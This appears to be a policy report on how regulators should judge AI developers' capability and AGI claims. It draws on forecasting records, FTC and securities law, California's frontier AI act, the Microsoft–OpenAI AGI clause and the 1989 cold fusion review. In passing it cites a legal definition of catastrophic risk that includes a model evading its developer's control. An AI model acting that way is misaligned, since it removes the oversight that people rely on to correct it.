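| | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
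| 2025 preprint, hard cases | 85.5% | 20% | 65.5 points |
| 2026 study, very hard cases | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| 2026 study, typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 points |

The system's score on hard cases hardly changed between the studies, and the gap narrowed mostly because the doctors scored higher in the second. The reference materials may not explain all of that rise, since different doctors took part. The system did beat doctors at these simulations, but the original claim overstated the margin. Microsoft ran both studies, and peer reviewers don't normally repeat experiments, so publication in *Science* is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The studies are also far from demonstrating "medical superintelligence", because they tested diagnosis in simulated cases, while doctors also examine and treat real patients.

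### Claims that were right, or too modest

Anthropic's narrow claim about protein design held up. According to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude successfully designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with 10–15% in a typical project. Adaptyv Bio, the outside laboratory, concluded that Claude was at least expert-level at operating protein design tools, but said that AI could not yet solve all diseases.

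OpenAI warned that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. The UK government's test later supported that rating, so the warning was too modest.

An older warning has held up less well. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, because it feared that people would use it for fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages over nine months, and two young researchers published their own copy in that time. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, and people did later use stronger models for spam and fraud. But in 2019 it had little evidence beyond the quality of the writing, whereas outsiders could test Astra by seeing whether it broke into a network.

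### Forecasts compared with 18 months of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts that had come due by October 2026. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

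Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest error was about unsolved mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast that AI would solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, and AI did so in less than two years. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which Gary Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy".

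Todd says forecasts like his were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that when scores grow by a steady multiple, a rise from 2% to 4% suggests a later rise from 10% to 20%, not 12%.

Todd chose which forecasts to include, and he has some interest in the result because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Other scorers reached different results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 40%, was almost exactly right, but whose forecast for a hacking benchmark was 20 percentage points too low. The scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure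 they later revised to about 75%.

Company leaders do much worse on AI Forecast Ledger, a website that records what it calls the "loudest" predictions. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would be writing 90% of code by then. The website counts a forecast that comes true late as a miss, whereas Todd gives credit for being close. The website's rule suits a regulator who must plan for a particular year, but it doesn't distinguish an event that comes a year late from one that never comes.

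### What the economy shows so far

Claims about economic effects are the hardest to confirm, because other people have to change how they work before the effects appear. In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later, the essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, on Narayanan and Kapoor's website, called mass displacement of this kind unlikely. At the time, American unemployment was below 5% and growth was about average. These figures show no sign of mass displacement yet, but they don't refute Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030.

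A real ability may have a smaller effect than people expect, as in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A developer could truthfully report the 180% figure, and a legislator might mistake it for the increase in output.

Revenue is easier to measure, but whether it was disappointing depends on which forecast it is compared with. OpenAI's revenue was reportedly $20 billion below the company's earlier projections (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026), but in the same year its combined revenue with Anthropic exceeded the superforecasters' forecast. Revenue also shows only that customers are paying for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

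### Why these cases can't give a success rate

The percentage of claims in the first table that held up would be a poor estimate of how often developers are right, because the cases are not a random sample. Journalists write about claims that turn out to be spectacular or wrong, but not about accurate figures deep in a system card.

Suppose developers make 100 claims and 90 are true. If the press covers all ten false claims but only nine of the true ones, more than half of the claims readers hear about will be false, although only 10% of all the claims are.

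Developers' choices bias the record in the other direction. A company can try a demonstration 50 times and announce only the time it worked, and it can leave out tests that went badly. Claims that are easy to check are also more likely to be recorded as "confirmed", which favours claims about mathematics over claims about economics. A better record would start with a list of every capability claim the main developers made in a set period, such as the first half of a year, written before anyone knew the results, but nobody appears to have published such a record.

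### The weight of a developer's word

The cases still show where claims tend to go wrong. When a developer described a particular result and gave outsiders the means to check it, as with the unit distance proof and the protein binders, the result held up. Most of the errors and disputes were about what the result meant: whether it was new, how much people had helped, how doctors would have done with a textbook, or what it would do to the economy.

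A regulator can therefore provisionally believe a narrow claim that comes with evidence, while asking to see it. A claim that AI did something alone deserves little weight until the developer hands over the instructions, the logs, a list of human interventions and the number of failed attempts. A specialist in the field should check any claim of novelty, since even Barreto and Price, who were looking for an unsolved problem, missed a paper by Erdős himself. Official statistics are better evidence of economic effects than anything a developer can offer. If a company's leader says a capability is six months away, Todd's rule suggests preparing for it to arrive at any time from then until a year later.

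In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians tell policymakers "Don't believe the hype" and advise them to consult experts instead of press releases, because companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. The mathematicians also object to treating success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of general reasoning. Both points are sound, but officials can't assume that every announcement is inflated. An official who assumed this after Weil's post in late 2025 would have been badly prepared for the following year.

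## What do existing law and other fields require of an extraordinary claim?

Under the mathematicians' advice, officials have to look for evidence themselves, but American law already requires companies to do some of that work. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, forbids advertisers to make an objective claim about a product "without having a reasonable basis, at the time the claim is made". According to the FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, that basis must be competent and reliable evidence, and claims about health or safety need scientific evidence. A company that knows of the notice and breaks the rule can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation.

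### Evidence first, advertisement second

An advertiser who makes a claim without enough evidence breaks the rule even if the claim turns out to be true. The FTC may consider later evidence when deciding whether to bring a case or what an order should say, but not as a substitute for the evidence the company should have had when it made the claim. If OpenAI's "critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra had been an advertising claim, the FTC would have asked what OpenAI had found by September, not what the UK government found in December.

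Under an FTC policy statement, the amount of evidence a company needs for a claim depends on factors including the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and the amount that experts in the field consider reasonable. The evidence can come from the company's own tests, so a claim can satisfy the FTC without independent verification.

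Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose writing found 53% accuracy, only slightly better than chance if half the texts came from AI. Workado had said it developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Even if the tool was 98% accurate on academic writing, the claim could have misled a customer who wanted to check news articles.

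The complaint alleged that the 98% claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate evidence for it at the time (Federal Register, 2025). The FTC could therefore have won without establishing the tool's true accuracy. Under the final order, Workado must have competent evidence before it advertises how well such a product works, and must keep that evidence. It is less clear what counts as competent, but the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects the standard for AI to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

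DoNotPay came closer to claiming general intelligence when it sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC charged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that it could replace professional services. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

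Calling a model AGI, as OpenAI's Charter defines the term, amounts to extending DoNotPay's claim to most professions. If a developer advertised a model that way, the natural evidence would be a comparison with people who do the work, such as the GDPval result that was missing for Astra.

The FTC works slowly compared with AI developers. Its settlement with DoNotPay required the company to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, but the FTC did not file its complaint until September 2024 or finalize the order until early 2025. OpenAI replaced Astra with a stronger model in less than three months. The rule therefore probably helps with frontier AI mainly by prompting a company's lawyers to ask for the evidence before the advertisement appears.

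### What investors may not be told

Securities law protects people who buy shares. Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact, and half-truths, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It covers private start-ups as well as listed companies. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show that the speaker lied or was reckless, which the FTC does not have to show in an advertising case.

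In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. He had told them that Nate's AI completed online purchases without human help. Prosecutors alleged that the actual automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines and elsewhere made the purchases by hand.

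The case matters for AGI because claims that an AI worked alone are among the hardest for outsiders to check. Critics of Google's operating-system claim, for example, could only point out that the company had not released the logs. The SEC can demand a company's internal records and question its staff under oath, but only if it suspects a violation of securities law. It can't investigate an announcement merely because a legislature wants to know whether it is true.

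OpenAI now has more reason to be careful about what it tells investors. In June 2026 the company, valued at $852 billion, said it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. A company that makes such an offering is liable for material misstatements in its registration statement even if it made them honestly. Congress gave listed companies some protection for their forecasts but excluded initial public offerings. A prediction that AGI will arrive in two years could therefore carry much more legal risk in a prospectus than on a podcast.

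### Opinions and test scores

The claim "This is AGI" may escape both sets of rules because it can pass as an opinion. *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, explains that advertisers don't need evidence for claims that can't be proved true or false, or for exaggerations that no one is likely to believe. The FTC also generally leaves honest opinions alone if consumers understand whose opinion they are hearing and how much it is worth. Brockman told reporters that he "personally believed" OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Insider Monkey's *OpenAI Declares “AGI Era” With Astra Launch*. To prove him wrong, a regulator would have to show either that he didn't believe it or that the statement implied something false.

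The Supreme Court dealt with the second possibility in *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about a registration statement. It held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors if the speaker leaves out facts about how they formed it. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. By the same reasoning, "we believe this is AGI" could mislead investors if the company hadn't tested the model against some definition and investors would assume that it had.

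In advertising, the label "AGI" can also imply more than the speaker meant. The FTC holds advertisers responsible for every reasonable interpretation of an advertisement, including claims it only implies. A small business owner who sees "AGI" on a subscription page might reasonably conclude that the product can do most office work unsupervised. The developer would need evidence for that claim, regardless of what its president said he personally believed.

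A test score leaves a company much less room for interpretation. Whether Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own software around it is a matter of fact. But an accurate score can still deceive by omission, as this one would if OpenAI advertised it next to a rival's score from the Standard harness without saying that the setups differed.

These rules favor developers that make vague claims. Announcing a new era is fairly safe because it gives a regulator no exact figure to disprove. This is another reason to require any company that announces AGI to state its definition of the term.

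### California's ban on false statements about catastrophe

Officials and people who live near a chemical plant that hackers might attack are often neither customers nor investors. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects the public more directly. It bars developers of the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. It also bars the biggest companies from misstating whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

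The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve specific conduct, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Calling a model AGI probably doesn't violate the ban, since the label implies nothing definite about any of these dangers. Assurances of safety are much more likely to violate it. If OpenAI had known that Astra's true refusal rate was far below the one it reported, it could have broken the law even if nobody bought anything because of the figure. The ban could also cover a company that exaggerated a catastrophic danger to advertise its model's power.

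The act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to stay silent about risks they weren't sure of. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 would probably qualify, even though little misuse followed. Unlike the FTC's rule for advertisements, the ban doesn't require a developer to have evidence before it speaks. The state has to show that the statement was false or misleading.

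The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the biggest developers face it. At their July 2026 rate of revenue, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $1 million about every five minutes. The embarrassment of being sued by the state's attorney general may deter them more than the fine.

### A contract in which AGI had consequences

Microsoft and OpenAI had a more direct financial reason than any regulator to settle what AGI meant. Until October 2025, OpenAI could trigger the AGI clause in their agreement by itself, according to TechRadar, although a reported profit test would have limited its freedom to do so. An early declaration would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, so Microsoft had reason to want someone else to check the claim.

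Several of Microsoft's rights depended on the expert panel that the October 2025 terms introduced. Microsoft told investors that its revenue share, its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property and Azure's exclusivity as the cloud service for OpenAI's programming interface would continue "until AGI or through 2030". Willison records that its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

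The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, it had to stay below a limit on computing power, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The limit was well above what companies were using to train models at the time. Computing power is much easier to measure than general intelligence, which may be why the companies used it for the part of the deal that applied immediately.

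In February 2026, the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again and removed AGI from the terms they announced.

| Period | Who would decide that AGI had arrived | What would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI, reportedly with a profit test from 2023 | Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the AGI technology |
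| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI would declare it and an expert panel would verify it | Microsoft's revenue share, exclusivity and research rights would end |
| Since April 27, 2026 | Nobody | No change under the announced terms |

Microsoft and OpenAI announced their latest terms in April 2026. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI still pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue, now up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's products still appear first on Azure unless Microsoft can't or won't support them, but OpenAI may sell them through any cloud provider. It already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud services, as Foley (2026) points out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, so the amendment partly formalized what the company was already doing.

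The panel clause lasted six months and OpenAI never invoked it, so nobody knows whether it would have worked. The companies' announcements did not name the experts or publish the definition. The two companies, which are among the best-informed parties in the world and had billions of dollars at stake, then chose fixed dates and a cap instead of a decision about AGI. Legislators who want to write AGI into a statute should probably take that as a warning. But dates were a good substitute only because the companies were dividing money. A safety rule with a fixed start date might take effect years before the danger or after it.

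### Testing quantum computers in stages

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) faces a similar problem with quantum computers, which use the physics of very small systems to do certain calculations that ordinary computers can't do in a reasonable time. Many companies say they will soon build a useful one. In July 2024 DARPA started the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative to find out whether any of them can do it by 2033. The agency defines success as "utility-scale operation", meaning that the value of the machine's computations exceeds its cost. Calculating that value takes judgement, but the definition excludes machines that are technically impressive but have no practical use.

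DARPA asks for more evidence at each stage and pays more for it.

| Stage | What a company does | Maximum award | Active companies on October 8, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Describes a machine and a plausible way to build it soon | $1 million | 2 |
| B | Plans the research, identifies the risks and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million | 7 |
| C | Works with government testers to establish that the machine can be built and will operate as designed | $300 million | 6 |

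*DARPA's quantum benchmarking push* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that the first Stage A lasted six months and involved 16 companies, and that two more came from an earlier DARPA programme. DARPA's *Stage B Selection* lists 11 companies in Stage B by November 2025. In March 2026 DARPA also invited companies it had not yet funded, and was particularly interested in distinct approaches. By October 2026 it had evaluated more than 20 organisations. Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ were then in Stage C, along with Microsoft and PsiQuantum, which had come through the earlier programme.

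DARPA has not yet confirmed that any company can build a useful machine. It estimates that at least one is more likely than not to do so by 2033, but says that none may succeed. The stages are not a ranking of the companies. Google was still in Stage A in October 2026, partly because it joined later than most. A company can also be missing from the list just because it is waiting for its next contract.

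DARPA can admit a company to the final stage without endorsing its claim. In February 2025 Microsoft announced a chip based on an unusual kind of qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. The editors of *Nature* noted that the accompanying paper was not evidence for the particles on which the design depends, and several physicists were sceptical. Microsoft was by then in the final phase of DARPA's earlier programme because the agency thought the plan worth testing in detail, but the agency had not settled the physicists' dispute.

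In Stage C, a full team of government testers examines components, subsystems and algorithms as companies build them. The programme's manager, Joe Altepeter, said the testers would do this "without slowing the companies down", according to Data Center Dynamics. The agency pays the companies and chooses the testers, so the testers don't depend on the companies for fees, whereas a private AI auditor may. This arrangement would cost $1.8 billion if all six companies in Stage C received the maximum.

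### How the Energy Department judged cold fusion

In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a simple electrochemical cell. They had used a palladium electrode to pass a current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium, and they reported more heat than chemistry could explain. If they were right, fusion might have provided a cheap and almost unlimited source of energy. Within weeks, Utah's legislature set aside $5 million for the research.

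In April the energy secretary, James Watkins, asked his department's Energy Research Advisory Board to assess the claim. Its 25-member panel worked for six months, according to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). The members attended a workshop in Santa Fe, visited laboratories, and read published papers and private reports. National laboratories sent results from their own attempts. One laboratory had looked for neutrons and electromagnetic radiation from several kinds of cell and found none above background.

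The panel could look for radiation because fusion leaves products that chemistry doesn't. The two usual reactions between deuterium nuclei release 3.27 and 4.03 million electronvolts (MeV), and they happen about equally often. The average is 3.65 MeV. One watt is about 6.2 × 10¹² MeV per second, so each watt of heat would need

6.2 × 10¹² ÷ 3.65 ≈ 1.7 × 10¹² reactions per second.

About half of these fusion reactions emit a neutron. A cell producing one watt by ordinary fusion would emit roughly 850 billion neutrons a second, enough to endanger anyone nearby. A laboratory that found heat but far fewer neutrons had good reason to suspect a measurement error. Supporters could reply only that some unknown nuclear process produced the heat without the usual radiation.

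By July the panel had drafted its conclusion that the evidence was "not persuasive" and did not justify special research centres (Los Angeles Times, *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*). The final report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), reached Watkins in November. Even supporters admitted that the experiments worked only sometimes, for reasons they didn't understand, so they could dismiss any careful failure as one of the times it hadn't worked. The panel therefore said that it could not prove or disprove every claim, rather than that cold fusion was impossible, and it was sympathetic to modest funding for well-designed experiments.

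The Department of Energy accepted this advice, starting no special programme but staying open to good proposals through its normal funding process. In late 2003 a group of scientists asked it to look again, and the Department of Energy's *Report of the Review of Low Energy Nuclear Reactions* (2004) reached much the same conclusion as in 1989. The 1989 panel gave the government a usable answer in months without waiting for certainty, and the government could reconsider when someone brought new evidence.

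### Applying these reviews to AI

Both reviews needed a target that outsiders could recognise. DARPA chose its own, and for cold fusion the target came from physics. OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber model is precise enough for a similar review, but an expert panel on AGI would have to spend its first months agreeing on a definition, and its verdict would apply only to that definition.

DARPA's stages suit forecasts best. If a developer tells a government that it will automate AI research within two years, officials could ask for a plan, the main obstacles, and intermediate results that would show well before the deadline whether the plan was working. The stages are less useful for a model that already exists, because testers can examine it directly.

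AI regulators could easily adopt the Energy Department's use of outside experts, but those experts would have less theory to rely on. Established physics gave the cold fusion panel strong reasons for doubt before it saw any results. Researchers have no comparable theory of what AI can't do, and many of them badly underestimated its progress in mathematics. A panel on AI would therefore have to rely more on tests and less on its members' sense of what is plausible. Failed tests would also be hard to interpret, as they were with cold fusion. A developer can say that testers used the wrong prompts, much as supporters of cold fusion said that a cell hadn't worked that day, and the developer will sometimes be right.

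The largest difference between AI and these cases is timing. No one was selling cold fusion reactors in 1989, and no useful quantum computer was for sale when DARPA began its review, so the public faced little danger while the experts worked. OpenAI, however, released Astra on the day Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. A six-month review starting that day would end in March 2027, more than three months after OpenAI released a stronger model. An AI panel would have to report while people were already using the models, and follow the models as they changed, as DARPA's testers follow the companies in Stage C.

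## What can go wrong when policy rests on an unverified claim?

A government that can't wait for a panel's report has to rely partly on the developer's word. Officials who act on a false claim may neglect more urgent problems or adopt rules that mainly suit the developer, while those who ignore a true one lose time to prepare. Critics of AI hype mostly write about the harms of acting on false claims, and the evidence for those harms is uneven.

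### Do AGI claims draw attention away from present harms?

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". Officials are distracted when they spend their time on a machine that may never exist and neglect the software people already use. Distortion would be a problem even if they had unlimited time, because an official who sees today's systems as early versions of an all-powerful machine will look for ways to contain them, when it might be more useful to ask who is using them and for what.

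Writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy (2023) made a more practical argument in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He accepted that a government could in theory address both present and hypothetical risks, but thought that limited money, attention and political capital would force it to choose. His main example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI developers. These covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which left out the products already on sale. He also feared that treating AI as a national security issue would move decisions to forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

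Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical arguments are out of date. He wrote that AI systems couldn't cope with unfamiliar events, but three years later GPT-6 Astra could learn games it had never seen. The gap in the White House commitments was temporary, since every frontier model now on sale is more powerful than those of 2023. But his argument about priorities doesn't depend on AI being weak, because an agency with ten investigators has to choose between cases even if all the dangers are real.

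The best experimental evidence is about the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI threatening humanity's existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. In the second experiment, people who read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this borderline result did not recur in the third and largest experiment.

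These results count against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they are much weaker evidence about governments, which have fixed budgets and crowded timetables. In addition, the experiments tested warnings of catastrophe, while a company that announces AGI usually promises benefits.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. For instance, talk of existential risk has to cause more hype and investment, and the hype has to take effort away from present harms. Either step could fail. Total attention can also grow. Mentions of AI in the world's legislative proceedings rose from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023, according to CFG's *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for European policymakers, though that count doesn't show which harms the legislators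 discussed.

The 2026 record offers little evidence that AGI claims distract regulators from present harms. The June executive order dealt with hacking, which was already a problem. The reported terms of the September accord mention cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats but not discrimination, privacy or jobs. That omission fits the critics' account, but officials may have thought the listed threats were more urgent. Showing that resources were diverted would require finding an agency that cut its work on present harms because of an AGI claim, and nobody appears to have found one.

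### Developers as the main source of facts about themselves

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads to policy that puts its private interests ahead of the public's. The term doesn't cover good rules that a company persuaded an agency to adopt, or bad rules that an agency wrote without industry influence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely, all of which apply to AI: fast innovation, an industry that knows more than its regulators, and concentrated resources.

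For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society. They asked the experts which channels of influence mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies run workshops for officials on which AI harms matter |
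| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists hold private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories and supply their computing power |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Executives dismiss outside experts as out of date |
| Information overload | 1 | Many companies send comments to a standards agency |

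A capability claim can influence policy through several of these channels at once. It puts a topic on the agenda, and only the developer has the facts needed to discuss it. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would produce weak AI rules or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, although commentators often suspect large AI companies of wanting strict rules that would shut out smaller rivals. Most interviewees also thought that American AI policy had not yet been captured. Wei and colleagues did not invite anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the sample lacks a current insider's view of the companies' side. The interviews are good evidence of how influence works but can't show how often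 it changes a rule.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of regulatory capture in 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments, trade associations and civil society groups contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material.

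Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably don't capture regulators through public comments alone, though they note that companies can also use lobbying, congressional testimony and the media. Counting citations may also miss the influence that matters most here, because a developer that tells an agency what its unreleased model can do has no outside source to cite. Few citations could therefore mean either that a company is contributing little information or that it is asking the agency to take its word.

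Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found 249 cases that fitted their patterns of capture in 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025. The most common were contentious interpretations of existing law and the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The articles covered three international summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, when lobbying was likely to be intense. A company that says regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, but that doesn't show that it succeeded or that its argument was wrong.

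In 2026, governments and the public depended on developers for information. For months, the only public evidence for Astra's "critical" cyber rating came from OpenAI and a company that tests models for security risks. The public still has only OpenAI's account of what American officials thought of the model. The administration discussed its review framework with industry while withholding it from everyone else, and the companies covered by the September accord helped set its deadlines. All of this makes capture easier but doesn't establish it, which would require evidence that the companies' influence produced a worse policy than the government would otherwise have chosen.

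### Rules that depend on a word

The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft is the best-documented case of a rule built on the AGI label, which for years determined what would happen to Microsoft's commercial rights. When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered any contract terms and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A court would struggle to apply a statute that used the word in that sense.

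The two companies could remove the clause by agreement, but a legislature would have to amend a statute, and any company that benefited from the old wording would have a reason to oppose the change. The White House commitments of 2023 had a related weakness because they referred to the "current" frontier, which changes with every major release.

In public law, this harm is still mostly a risk. Trump's September order adopted the term "super intelligence" before anyone had drafted a legal definition, but the change of name imposed no duty on developers. Harm could follow if a later rule used the term to decide which companies it covered.

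### Fear of losing a race

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies regularly tell policymakers that the United States must avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "AI arms race" with China. Lobbyists in Europe make similar appeals to national interest. Two of the experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company.

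An AGI claim makes this argument sound more urgent. If the first country to build AGI gains a lasting advantage, even a few months of safety testing could seem too long to wait. But a more powerful model can also do more damage if its developer releases it carelessly, so an official who believes the claim has more reason both to hurry and to test. The case for an exemption works only if the official counts the benefits the claim implies but ignores the added danger.

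Fear of a rival can also lead to stricter rules. O'Shaughnessy worried that belief in imminent superintelligence would push Washington towards more extreme limits on China's access to chips, at the risk of a wider conflict. If the claim were false, the damage to foreign relations might be much harder to undo than an exemption for a domestic company.

The lobbying is well documented, but there is no public evidence that an AGI claim led to an exemption in 2026. The federal review of frontier models was voluntary both before and after Brockman spoke, and California's binding law on frontier developers had been in force since January.

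### Would repeated false alarms weaken later warnings?

An official who has heard several warnings come to nothing will reasonably give less weight to the next one. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that developers warn about 90% of the dangerous ones. If they also warn about a share f of the harmless ones, the chance that a model with a warning is really dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f).

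| Share of harmless models that get a warning | Chance that a warning is right |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 10% |

In the last row, the warning is worthless because officials already knew that one model in ten was dangerous. At 50%, most warnings are false, but each one still raises the estimated chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 17%. That might justify a minor precaution, such as asking hospitals to install their software updates sooner. Officials would be wrong to assume that an often mistaken source provides no useful information.

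Nobody appears to have measured whether false alarms about AI have made officials less responsive, and one prominent case suggests they haven't. Little misuse followed OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2, and company leaders had made many predictions that came true late or not at all. Yet American officials warned large banks about Claude Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced it. They may have been responding to better evidence, since Mythos was finding real flaws in software. Warning fatigue could still exist among the thousands of smaller organisations that have to repair such flaws.

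### What does a company's interest prove?

Several critics argue that AGI is chiefly a way to raise money and avoid scrutiny. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of transformation as central to companies' pitch to investors. In Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the term's vagueness helps companies escape accountability and attract public spending. The critics are right that developers have a motive to exaggerate. That motive makes a developer's word weaker evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false, so an official still needs to examine the model.

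Developers can also profit from playing down danger. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a common industry argument that the people who build AI aren't worried about it because they understand how it works. A regulator who discounts every alarming statement as marketing but accepts the reassuring ones is assuming that companies gain only from raising alarm. A developer may also avoid a delay to its release by saying nothing about a dangerous ability.

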